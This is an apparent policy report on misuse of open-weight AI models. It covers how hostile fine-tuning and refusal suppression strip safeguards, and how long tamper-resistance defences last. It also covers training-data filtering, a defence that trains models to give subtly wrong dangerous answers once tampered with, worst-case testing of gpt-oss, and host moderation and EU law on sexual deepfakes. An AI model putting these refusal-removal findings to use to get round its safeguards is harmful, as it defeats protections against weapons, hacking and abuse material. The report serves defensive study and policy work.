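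Researchers who propose these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed results from outside testers, which were less favourable, and concluded that the best defences last for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

In each training step, the program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights once. Batch sizes vary, so comparing tests of guardrails by their number of steps can exaggerate the difference between them. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the developers of one well-known defence tested it for up to 500 steps, covering at most 64,000 examples. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models for 10,000 steps, covering 160,000 examples, which is twenty times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

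Outsiders have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their developers' own tests. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, and that a model that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that published defences against fine-tuning also fail against simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The five defended models in TamperBench failed too.

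Defences that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. They may still not last long enough to matter. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded language model families released in 2025. Developers could use the technique without documenting it, but they have little commercial reason to adopt a defence that makes their product worse.

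### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge, which is harder than undoing a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea on biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and changed only the training text. One program flagged documents containing specialist terms, and in some versions a second program judged whether the flagged documents were about the dangerous subject. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents. Even the version with two programs used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

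The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, on which random guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, so filtering removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format that hid the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed scores on unrelated subjects.

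The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

This hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think the shortage of good training text may be a larger one. They used a collection of 24,453 documents that contains only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, yet its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the related tests. Assembling a collection of actual dangerous material would take more expertise.

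Filtering failed when the team gave the models a passage that contained the answer, because they could still read it and reason about it. Adding one of the later-stage defences helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring if the person is a beginner and the passage is a research paper. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would also be worse at searching for the right paper, as human beginners are, but they know of no direct test in large models.

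The study tested only small, fairly weak models that had not been trained to chat, and it covered only one subject. Some of the support for filtering comes from people involved in the study. Stephen Casper is a lead author of both the study and the later review, and the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, ranks the choice of training data among its two most important measures. The institute also cites similar results from Anthropic, so the case for filtering doesn't depend on one team.

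### Harder cases for filtering

Filtering has given weaker results on a much stronger model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology collections by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability but without the same cut. After the team removed both models' refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The biology data that remained may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from.

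Hacking may be harder to filter than biology, because the skills for attacking and defending software are closely related. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit the attacking skills without damaging the defensive ones.

### Teaching safety from the start of training

In safety pretraining, developers filter the data used in the first stage of training and add material that teaches the model about safety. They rewrite unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tag text as harmful or safe, and add conversations in which a model refuses harmful requests. They hope the model's caution will then depend on many internal signals, so that suppressing a single refusal direction won't remove it.

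Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights, each trained with a different mixture of these ingredients. They gave every version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after suppressing its refusal direction. The version with filtering and rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before the suppression, but stopped refusing many of them afterwards. The version with all the ingredients still refused most of the harmful prompts.

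They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3, which had no safety pretraining of this kind, and the attack removed none of its refusals either. Other researchers have removed refusals from Qwen3 models without much difficulty, so the attack in this experiment was probably weak, and the full mixture may have survived for that reason.

In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model from the same safety-pretraining project on harmful answers. It resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered version, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. Removing text before training had worked well for biology but barely worked here.

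To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can keep a model from learning facts but not propensities. A model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents and can't work it out without them. A propensity is a way of behaving, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, that needs no special facts. A model can pick it up from almost any text, and a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. They tested the claim about propensities on very small models.

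### Filtering the pictures an image generator learns from

Filtering training data matters more for image generators, which often have no mechanism for refusing requests. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured its effect by training the same generator several times with different shares of unsafe pictures. Felix Friedrich works partly for Black Forest Labs, which publishes open image models. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and disasters, so the results don't measure sexual images alone. The team gave each generator 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe pictures, and used an automatic classifier to judge the output.

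| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, harmful prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Models trained on more unsafe pictures produced more unsafe output, but only when the prompt asked for it. The differences in the last column are too small to mean anything. Three other classifiers gave different rates but the same pattern.

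The first small share of unsafe pictures in the training data had the largest effect. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four. A developer who removes only half of a large amount of unsafe material may therefore see almost no benefit, as OpenAI found with biology text. The share also mattered more than the number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into a collection of about 8 million, and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. Filtering did not measurably reduce the quality of the pictures the model generated.

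Even so, a generator trained without any pictures that the classifier flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe output for about one prompt in six. To check whether the classifier had missed some, the team removed every picture flagged by any of the four classifiers, about 15% of the remaining collection. The rate fell only to 13.6%. The original pictures were made by AI, so the team also tried filtered real pictures from the web, and the rate rose to 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a generator can combine individually safe elements into an unsafe picture. Replacing the component that processes the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings brought the rate down to 9.6%, the lowest in the study.

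Ordinary fine-tuning removed some of this protection. When the team fine-tuned the cleanest generator on a small set of attractive and entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly as high as that of the generator trained on the most unsafe pictures before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made that second generator less safe, so the cleanest one's rate of unsafe output was still about 7 percentage points lower.

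The prompts were far more hostile than those in normal use, so these rates don't predict what most users will see. The team did not test illegal imagery or deepfakes of particular people. The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of training pictures affects what a generator can make, but it gives little indication of how many abusive images a given filter would prevent.

### Which harms does filtering suit?

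These results can test the common argument that filtering works better for rare technical knowledge than for persuasive writing or human likeness, which depend on ordinary abilities. Filtering lasts only if developers can leave an ability out without making the model much less useful to everyone else, and if users cannot easily restore it.

| Ability | Can a developer leave it out? | Can a user put it back? |
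|---|---|---|
| Specialist biology | Largely | With difficulty, because good material is scarce |
| Hacking | Unclear, because defenders need similar skills | Unclear |
| Nudity in pictures | Partly | Easily |
| The face of a real person | Often, but only that person's face | Easily, from photographs |
| News and persuasive writing | Only by spoiling ordinary writing | Easily, from newspapers |

The argument holds for fake news. If a developer removed all journalism from the training data, someone could teach it back to the model with any newspaper archive for free, whereas the biology collection took experts and a large budget. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with supplied passages also supports the argument, since a forger likewise supplies the facts. None of these studies removed news or persuasive writing from a model's training data, so this conclusion is an inference, though a fairly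 safe one.

Filtering suits abilities that come from a recognisable set of examples the model can do without, whether or not those abilities are technical. Hacking is highly technical, but it may be too closely tied to useful security work for a developer to leave out. Nudity and sexual content are not technical, yet they responded more strongly to filtering than anything else Friedrich and colleagues measured. Pictures of hate and self-harm showed no clear response, because they depend more on what a scene means than on what any object in it looks like.

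The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open image generators released between 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Output showing hate or self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat, possibly because developers filtered nudity and little else. The overall rise doesn't necessarily mean that developers became careless, because better generators follow all prompts more faithfully, including harmful ones.

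Filtering nudity out of training data is useful against sexual deepfakes but easy to reverse. Hobbyists already retrain generators to produce sexual images, and pictures for retraining are plentiful. Filtering out the victim's face does little, because the person making the deepfake supplies the likeness. Casper and colleagues checked six image and video generators, most of them associated with deepfakes, and found that only two had documentation that mentioned choosing training data for safety.

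### Making a tampered model unreliable

Developers can also assume that someone will remove a model's refusals and try to make its dangerous answers useless. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft trained models to behave normally as released but to put a serious mistake into their answers to dangerous requests once someone has removed their refusals. A set of instructions might look complete and still fail because of one wrong quantity. He compares this to older tricks in computer security, such as planting false documents for a thief to steal.

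He trained the model by simulating the removal of its refusals and rewarding false answers only in that state. This kind of training worked in a harmless version, in which he taught a model to write a fixed marker phrase on certain prompts, but only under simulated tampering. The model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of answers in its normal state and in 99.98% after real tampering. When he taught the same phrase in the ordinary way, the model wrote it in 78% of answers in its normal state and almost never after tampering.

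He then tried the full defence on eight open models, using dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, and seven passed his tests. After tampering, between 51% and 90% of their answers contained what an AI judge considered a fatal flaw. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models without the defence.

A person can't easily tell whether a single answer is sound, but can compare many answers to the same question. Russinovich measured how often combining 64 answers in this way produced a fully correct procedure.

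| Model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with the defence | Correct procedures recovered from 64 answers, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

The last column is based on only 24 prompts per model, so 8.3% means two prompts. The same method recovered 18 of the 24 on Qwen3-14B without the defence, so the defence protected that model substantially. The defence mostly failed on Qwen3.5-27B, because the true values kept recurring while the false ones varied.

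Outside information also weakened the defence. When Russinovich trained the tampered Qwen3-14B further on another model's unchecked answers, its rate of flawed answers fell from 83% to about 30%. He also had a specialist grade a sample of answers without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The specialist confirmed most of the flaws but found others that the judge had missed. Correcting for the missed flaws roughly halved the estimated benefit of the defence.

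The defence could also mislead innocent people, including users of an application who don't know it runs on an altered model. A nurse asking about a fatal dose, or a safety officer asking about a dangerous reaction, could get a confident but wrong answer. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' false answers could make a procedure more dangerous, compared with 1.3% of undefended models' natural mistakes. He has not released any of the defended models, and writes that a release would need a clear warning. The defence also works only for new models, because if an unprotected version is already public, anyone can use that instead.

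The false answers spread to other harmful subjects that involve step-by-step instructions, but not to requests for persuasive writing, which contain no procedure to get wrong. Another error would hardly matter in a fake report that a candidate has withdrawn, because the report is already false. Fool's Gold therefore does not protect against fake news, and the experiments did not cover images.

### Testing the worst case before release

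If a guardrail can't survive release, a developer can still find out beforehand what the model will do without it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. It acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the released model for harm, so it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on a difficult science test. Next, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

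The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company already considered below its high-risk threshold. In biology, it scored slightly higher than the best open models of the time on some tests and matched them on others. The team had not given those models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the high-risk threshold in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

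This is a more realistic test than counting refusals in an unaltered model, because users will be able to alter the model they receive. The UK AI Security Institute ranks audits with full access to a model and the choice of training data as its two most important measures. But such audits are rare. Of the ten language model families whose documentation Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss had published results from tests of this kind. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it had a product to launch, and it ran the test, set the threshold and decided to release the model itself.

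OpenAI tested gpt-oss for catastrophic harm, so the model's passing reveals little about synthetic media. Wallace and colleagues did not try to make it better at propaganda, impersonation or fraud. The first step of their test is still relevant to those harms, because it showed that a skilled attacker can remove nearly all of the model's refusals with little loss of ability. OpenAI knew before release that this guardrail would not last. It judged the model safe enough to publish because of what it could not do in biology and hacking, although the model could easily write a convincing false news report.

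The result also reflects only what OpenAI's specialists could achieve in August 2025. Other people can keep trying newer methods on the same weights as long as copies exist.

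## What can model hosts and social platforms do?

A model host can set rules for uploads, choose what its search pages promote, put conditions on downloads, check the demos that run on its own computers, and remove files. These measures mostly affect people who don't yet have a model. Social platforms can act later, when someone posts a model's output, and they often don't need to know which model made it.

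### Where a host can step in

A model host could act at several points against an adapter that makes an image generator produce sexual pictures of a particular woman. It could reject the file at upload. Otherwise, it could leave the file out of search results, or release it only to logged-in adults who accept certain conditions. If the uploader also builds a demo, the host could check each request to the demo and each picture it produces. After a complaint, the host could delete the file and close the uploader's account.

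| Measure | Effect on a new visitor | Effect on someone who already has the files |
|---|---|---|
| Check at upload | The file never appears | Can't share it again on that host |
| Leaving it out of search and rankings | Has to know where to look | None |
| Conditions on downloads | Has to log in or accept terms | None |
| Checks on demos | Can't use the demo for abuse | None, if they can run the model themselves |
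| Removal | Has to find another source | None |
| Closing the account | Loses access to whatever the host deletes with it | Has to open another account to share again |

A check at upload does the most to restrict someone who already has a copy, because it applies each time they try to share it. It is also the hardest measure to carry out. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Nobody can tell what a model does by reading its weights, so the host has to run the model or trust its name and description.

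Hosts can control demos more easily than downloaded copies. When a demo runs on the host's computers, the host can restore the filters, labels and account checks that a downloaded copy lacks, although AI Forensics' audit found almost no demos with such checks. The host also controls its own rankings. AI Forensics accuses Hugging Face of helping users "compare, benchmark and optimize" tools for sexual deepfakes, and the editors it tested came from the top of the site's default ranking. If the host moved them down the list, fewer new users would find them, but people who had already downloaded one would still have it.

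### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face has long preferred light moderation. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value and encourages users and model makers to settle disputes between themselves, with the company "intervening only when necessary". Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists some of the tools the company gave them: a way to flag content, a tag for violent or sexual material, and licences that set conditions on use. These tools all rely on the uploader's honesty or on somebody complaining.

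The written rules are stricter than that approach suggests. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a ban on sexual content "created without explicit consent" and on any sexual content involving minors. 404 Media points out that the policy also forbids disinformation, phishing and scams. The company can delete content, block access to it, or suspend or close an account.

Pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, led Hugging Face to change its terms. The regulator had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to make sexual material depicting real children. Under the terms that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, users must take "appropriate steps" before uploading anything to minimise the risk that others could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of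 a breach, it must enforce the rule or risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The rule doesn't mention sexual deepfakes of adults, fake news or fraud.

None of this bans uncensored models. As Stokel-Walker explains, the policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for any of those things. The same reasoning protects a model used for fiction or medical questions, but it means moderators have to judge a producer's intentions, usually from what the producer has written about the model.

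### What the company removes

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same producer still had several uncensored models on the site. One was another altered GLM-5.3, with a more neutral name and conditions that users had to accept before downloading it. The producer claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other producers were openly offering models for attacks, and the makers of one said they had tested its ability to write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

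Moderators may have acted on a complaint about one listing and never seen the rest. Or they may have judged the listing by its name, in which case a producer could comply by choosing a blander name. GitHub uses a broader test for synthetic media tools. Its reviewers consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its instructions contain, which sites it links to and what kind of help its maintainers give. This test is harder to get around than a check on names, but reviewers have to read all of that material.

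Enforcement has also been inconsistent where the rule is clear. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen adapters for making sexual deepfakes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names showed the adapters were meant for a generator used mainly for pornography, and none had an age check. The year before, Transformer and 404 Media had found hundreds of similar tools aimed at female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of them, but most of the users Transformer had identified still seemed to have their accounts.

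Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of these files with explicit names, stored alongside other pornographic models. A text search could have found them, so the difficulty of inspecting weights is a poor excuse for hosting them.

AI Forensics' audit, published on 28 July, drew more official attention. Two days later Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked the company what review a demo goes through before it opens to the public, how many abusive tools it had removed, and how a victim can report one. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) also asks about press reports that the company admitted a "gap" in the safeguards that some makers of image editors use, and said that it isn't technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

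The second statement is only partly convincing. Different people write the demos, and some may pass the work to an outside service, so one filter for every request could be difficult to build. But a host can also test the demos. In an update on 5 August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that does this automatically and had used it to find demos on Hugging Face that could produce such images. The host would have to repeat the test because a demo can change after it passes, but this is still far less work than reading every request.

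Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, and the company doesn't appear to have published any. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). MLex reported that the Commission said it was examining the findings.

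On 3 September, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of late October, it expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key route for distributing AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Those questions concern competition, not deepfakes. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will keep supporting open models "from every model builder". He may only mean that Nvidia's rivals will stay welcome, and the promise doesn't settle what happens to uncensored models.

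### What happened after Civitai's ban

In May 2025, Civitai, a model host used mainly for image generators, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Payment companies had pressed it to change its rules because they didn't want to be associated with pornography made with such models. Researchers at the University of Zurich told 404 Media that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models.

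Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before it deleted models. Users had started organising an archive when the company first hinted at new rules, and they used that time to download models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 there, and hundreds of people were still looking for others to add.

About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on a single large host. That is a minimum, because the work was continuing and nobody could count the copies on private computers or smaller sites. The other nine-tenths may still exist, but because most of the models had not reappeared on that host, it would be wrong to say that the ban merely moved the problem.

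The ban also changed how people find the models. On Civitai, anyone could search for a model by typing an actress's name. On Hugging Face, the copies had generic names, so people needed a separate index to find out whom each one imitated. A committed collector will put up with this, but a teenager acting on impulse may not know that the index exists. The extra step therefore probably prevents more casual abuse than determined abuse. No one has published download figures from before and after the ban, so how much abuse it prevents is unknown.

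A text search misses models with generic names, but a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can identify exact copies whatever they are called. The Zurich researchers' list includes a fingerprint of each deleted file, which Hugging Face could compare with those of its own files. It would then have to decide whether any copies broke its rules, because its policy doesn't explicitly ban models that imitate real people. Hosts could also share such lists to warn each other about files they have banned.

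Because Civitai warned uploaders before deleting models, archivists were able to save more of them, but people who had uploaded harmless models also had a chance to retrieve their work. Two of the models that reappeared imitated Vladimir Putin. Somebody might want such a model for satire, but Civitai's rule made no exception for that. Payment companies can force a host to act much faster than a legislature can, but they act in their own commercial interests, and someone with a good reason to make a model of a politician can't appeal to them.

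### The protocol by Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute

If a host acts alone, some of the files it bans will probably appear elsewhere. The child safety organisation Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried to set common expectations for everyone who handles a model. Their joint protocol against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, announced on 17 December 2025, covers training, release, hosting and moderation (Thorn, 2025).

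Under the protocol described in AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, developers should reduce the risk that people can prompt a model to produce abuse material or adapt it to do so. Model hosts and other intermediaries should look for misuse, control access and have a process for responding to misuse. The protocol also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect abuse material reliably in training data and model outputs.

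The protocol's part about adaptation matters most for open models. A developer might test a generator, find that it produces nothing illegal, and publish it. If someone else then trains an adapter on photographs of a victim, the original test doesn't show what the model can do with that adapter. AISI accepts that checks on the original model can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run at home. The protocol also covers hosts because they are the next party who could notice the adapter.

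Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk discourages companies from testing whether their models can make such material, since a test could itself produce an illegal image. Britain is creating a legal exception for authorised testers.

AISI "encourages" organisations to adopt the protocol, which is voluntary and sets no penalties for hosts that ignore it. It is most useful to companies that already want to act, but regulators and journalists can also use it as a standard to hold other companies to. It covers only child sexual abuse material, though much of what it recommends for hosts would work equally well against sexual deepfakes of adults.

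### Watermarks, provenance labels and detectors

To check whether AI made a picture or article, a platform can look for a watermark, read a provenance label, or run a detector.

One kind of text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. Before each word, the generator uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly favours one half. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, usually give or take 7. If a text contains 130, a watermark is a far better explanation than chance, because unmarked text would reach that total less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-word post is too short for this test, because the same bias would produce about 13 favoured words instead of 10, and unmarked text reaches 13 about one time in eight.

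The software that picks each word adds the watermark by favoring certain words, and the model's weights work without this bias. A company that hosts a model runs that software, so its customers can't switch the watermark off, though heavy rewriting can weaken it. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home chooses the software and can leave the watermark out. Image generators have the same weakness when a separate program adds the watermark after the image is made. Even a watermark trained into the weights may not survive tampering.

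A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file that states which device or program made the file and how people have edited it since. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and some websites strip it from uploads. A forger with a local generator can avoid the signature by publishing a file with no record.

Both kinds of mark therefore identify only the output of people and companies that cooperate. A newspaper can sign its photographs so that readers can check a suspicious copy, and a platform can automatically label pictures from the large hosted generators. But most genuine photographs carry no record either, so a missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is real. Readers may come to trust anything without an "AI" label.

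A detector looks for traces that generators leave by accident, so it works without anyone's cooperation. Its mistakes become a serious problem on a large platform. Suppose users post a million pictures a day, 10,000 of them AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,000 pictures and wrongly flag 19,800.

| | AI-made | Not AI-made |
|---|---|---|
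| Pictures posted | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Pictures flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 |

Suppose a detector flags 28,800 pictures, and only 31% of them are AI-made. Any detector with a small error rate has this problem when real pictures vastly outnumber AI-made ones. A platform could use such a detector to choose pictures for people to review, but it would be reckless to delete everything flagged. Detectors also learn from the output of known generators, so they may miss pictures from a new or heavily altered one.

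Even a perfect detector would only identify whether media was made with AI, not whether it is harmful. Many AI-made pictures are harmless, and some of Storm-1516's false videos used actors. Labeling a sexual deepfake as AI-made is also little comfort to the person it depicts.

### Judging accounts instead of models

Social platforms have better evidence than the content alone. They can see when an account opened, what it posts, which other accounts post the same thing within minutes, and often whether one person seems to control several of them. For example, if forty accounts opened in the same week all share a link to a nine-day-old news site that falsely reports a candidate has withdrawn, the platform can slow the link's spread and investigate the accounts without establishing who or what wrote the article.

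Monitoring posting activity works equally well whether the content comes from an uncensored model, a hosted model or a hired writer. It also restores some of the oversight lost through open release, because platforms can still see that activity even when nobody can see what a local model writes.

Detecting coordinated fake accounts is less effective when real people spread the media. Storm-1516 relied on influencers with genuine accounts and followers, some of whom were reportedly paid. Platforms can require influencers to disclose payments, but may never learn of those that go undisclosed. Coordinated posting can also be ordinary political activity, such as campaign volunteers sharing the same link on the same evening. A platform that treats every such burst as manipulation will silence some of these volunteers. Platforms therefore need to look for several signs together, such as false identities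 as well as coordination, and give users a way to appeal.

Account patterns help least with a sexual deepfake that one pupil posts in a school group chat, because there may be only one account and one picture. The platform then depends on handling reports quickly and on blocking copies. After removing a picture, it can keep a fingerprint designed to recognise near-identical copies and use it to stop them being posted. The fingerprint doesn't recognise a new picture of the same person, so closing the account and acting on repeat offenders matter more than removing any single file.

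Child sexual abuse material is an exception to the rule that platforms needn't consider how something was made. Platforms should remove it whether or not AI made it, but investigators need to know if a real child is in danger. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found that the police and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives American platforms' reports, are left to identify AI-made items. Platform staff told the researchers they thought such items were still rare on their services. If they become more common, platforms could save investigators time searching for children who don't exist by passing on what they know about a file's origin, including any watermark or label.

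## What does the law forbid, and whom can it reach?

The law forbids many sexual deepfakes and, in some places, the tools that make them, but it doesn't forbid most political falsehoods. The European Union's new ban clearly covers a company that sells an undressing app. It covers a hobbyist who shares an altered model file much less clearly, and it probably doesn't cover someone who uses that file at home, so national criminal law would apply to that person instead.

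### The European ban

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists forbidden practices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had not proposed either ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments introduced them in March 2026, while the European Parliament put forward its own ban on non-consensual intimate content.

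The rules differ for providers, who develop a system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A provider of a general system can also break it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

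A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who retouches holiday photographs with an editor that has weak safeguards does not break it, even if the editor produces a nude picture by accident.

The European Union regulation opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them as the articles do. The recitals list acceptable safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals are more lenient and accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 95% of attempts greatly reduces the likelihood, but if an editor receives a million such requests, 50,000 still succeed.

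"Realistic" describes the person depicted, so the law covers a credible nude body even in an absurd setting. It does not cover cartoons. The law allows changing the background of an existing intimate picture, because this exposes no more of the person. A provider may still offer a system for making sexual pictures of consenting adults, but needs a way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

The two bans hardly affect uncensored language models. A written story is not an image, a video or a recording, and it would be a stretch to call it "similar material". The definitions in the child abuse ban come from a 2011 directive and cover visual depictions and live performances. Removing a chatbot's refusals therefore does not in itself breach either ban. The removal could become relevant if the language model also screens requests for an image or video generator.

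### Is a file of weights an AI system?

Article 5 forbids certain AI systems, but the Act treats models separately. According to a recital in the original 2024 Act, a model is a component of a system and becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A web demo or a downloadable photo-editing program is plainly a system, but on that reading a bare file of weights is not. An adapter is even harder to count as one, because it can't generate anything without a larger model.

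Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish digital-rights group in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, acknowledges that the ban may not cover the distribution of weights in the same way as a finished system. He then states flatly that anyone who makes an undressing adapter is the provider of a forbidden system and may not share it in the EU. The definitions don't support that much certainty. A court could still reach the same result, particularly if the uploader supplies the weights with ready-made code and instructions, because otherwise a provider could avoid the ban by leaving its customers to put two files in the same folder. The recitals also mention open-source releases by name, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to affect at least some of them.

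Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the general exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences does not apply to systems that fall under Article 5, or under Article 50, which covers labelling. An open licence is therefore no defence for those systems, but this rule does not make a model count as a system.

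The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's test, given in EOC's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Open models are also exempt from some of these duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the exemptions, which mostly concern documentation.

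Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, but only if the modification is very large. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes reaching it as an "indicative criterion", so it isn't a strict rule. If a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, further training would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion tokens. Removing the refusals by fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes one part in 500,000 of that. People who uncensor models will therefore almost never take on a model provider's duties this way.

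### A general image editor

Suppose a company releases an open-weight image editor with a web demo and a program for running the editor at home. The company advertises the editor for product photographs, so making sexual deepfakes is not its intended purpose.

The company could still break the ban. Most of the open editors AI Forensics tested undressed a woman on request, without any modification. If this editor does the same whenever someone asks, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the company needs adequate safeguards before it offers the editor in the EU.

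A filter may be enough for the demo, but the downloadable program is harder to safeguard because its user can switch the filter off. Under the recital, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and deleting one line of code is a minor change. Careful selection of training pictures is a better safeguard for the downloadable program because undoing it takes retraining.

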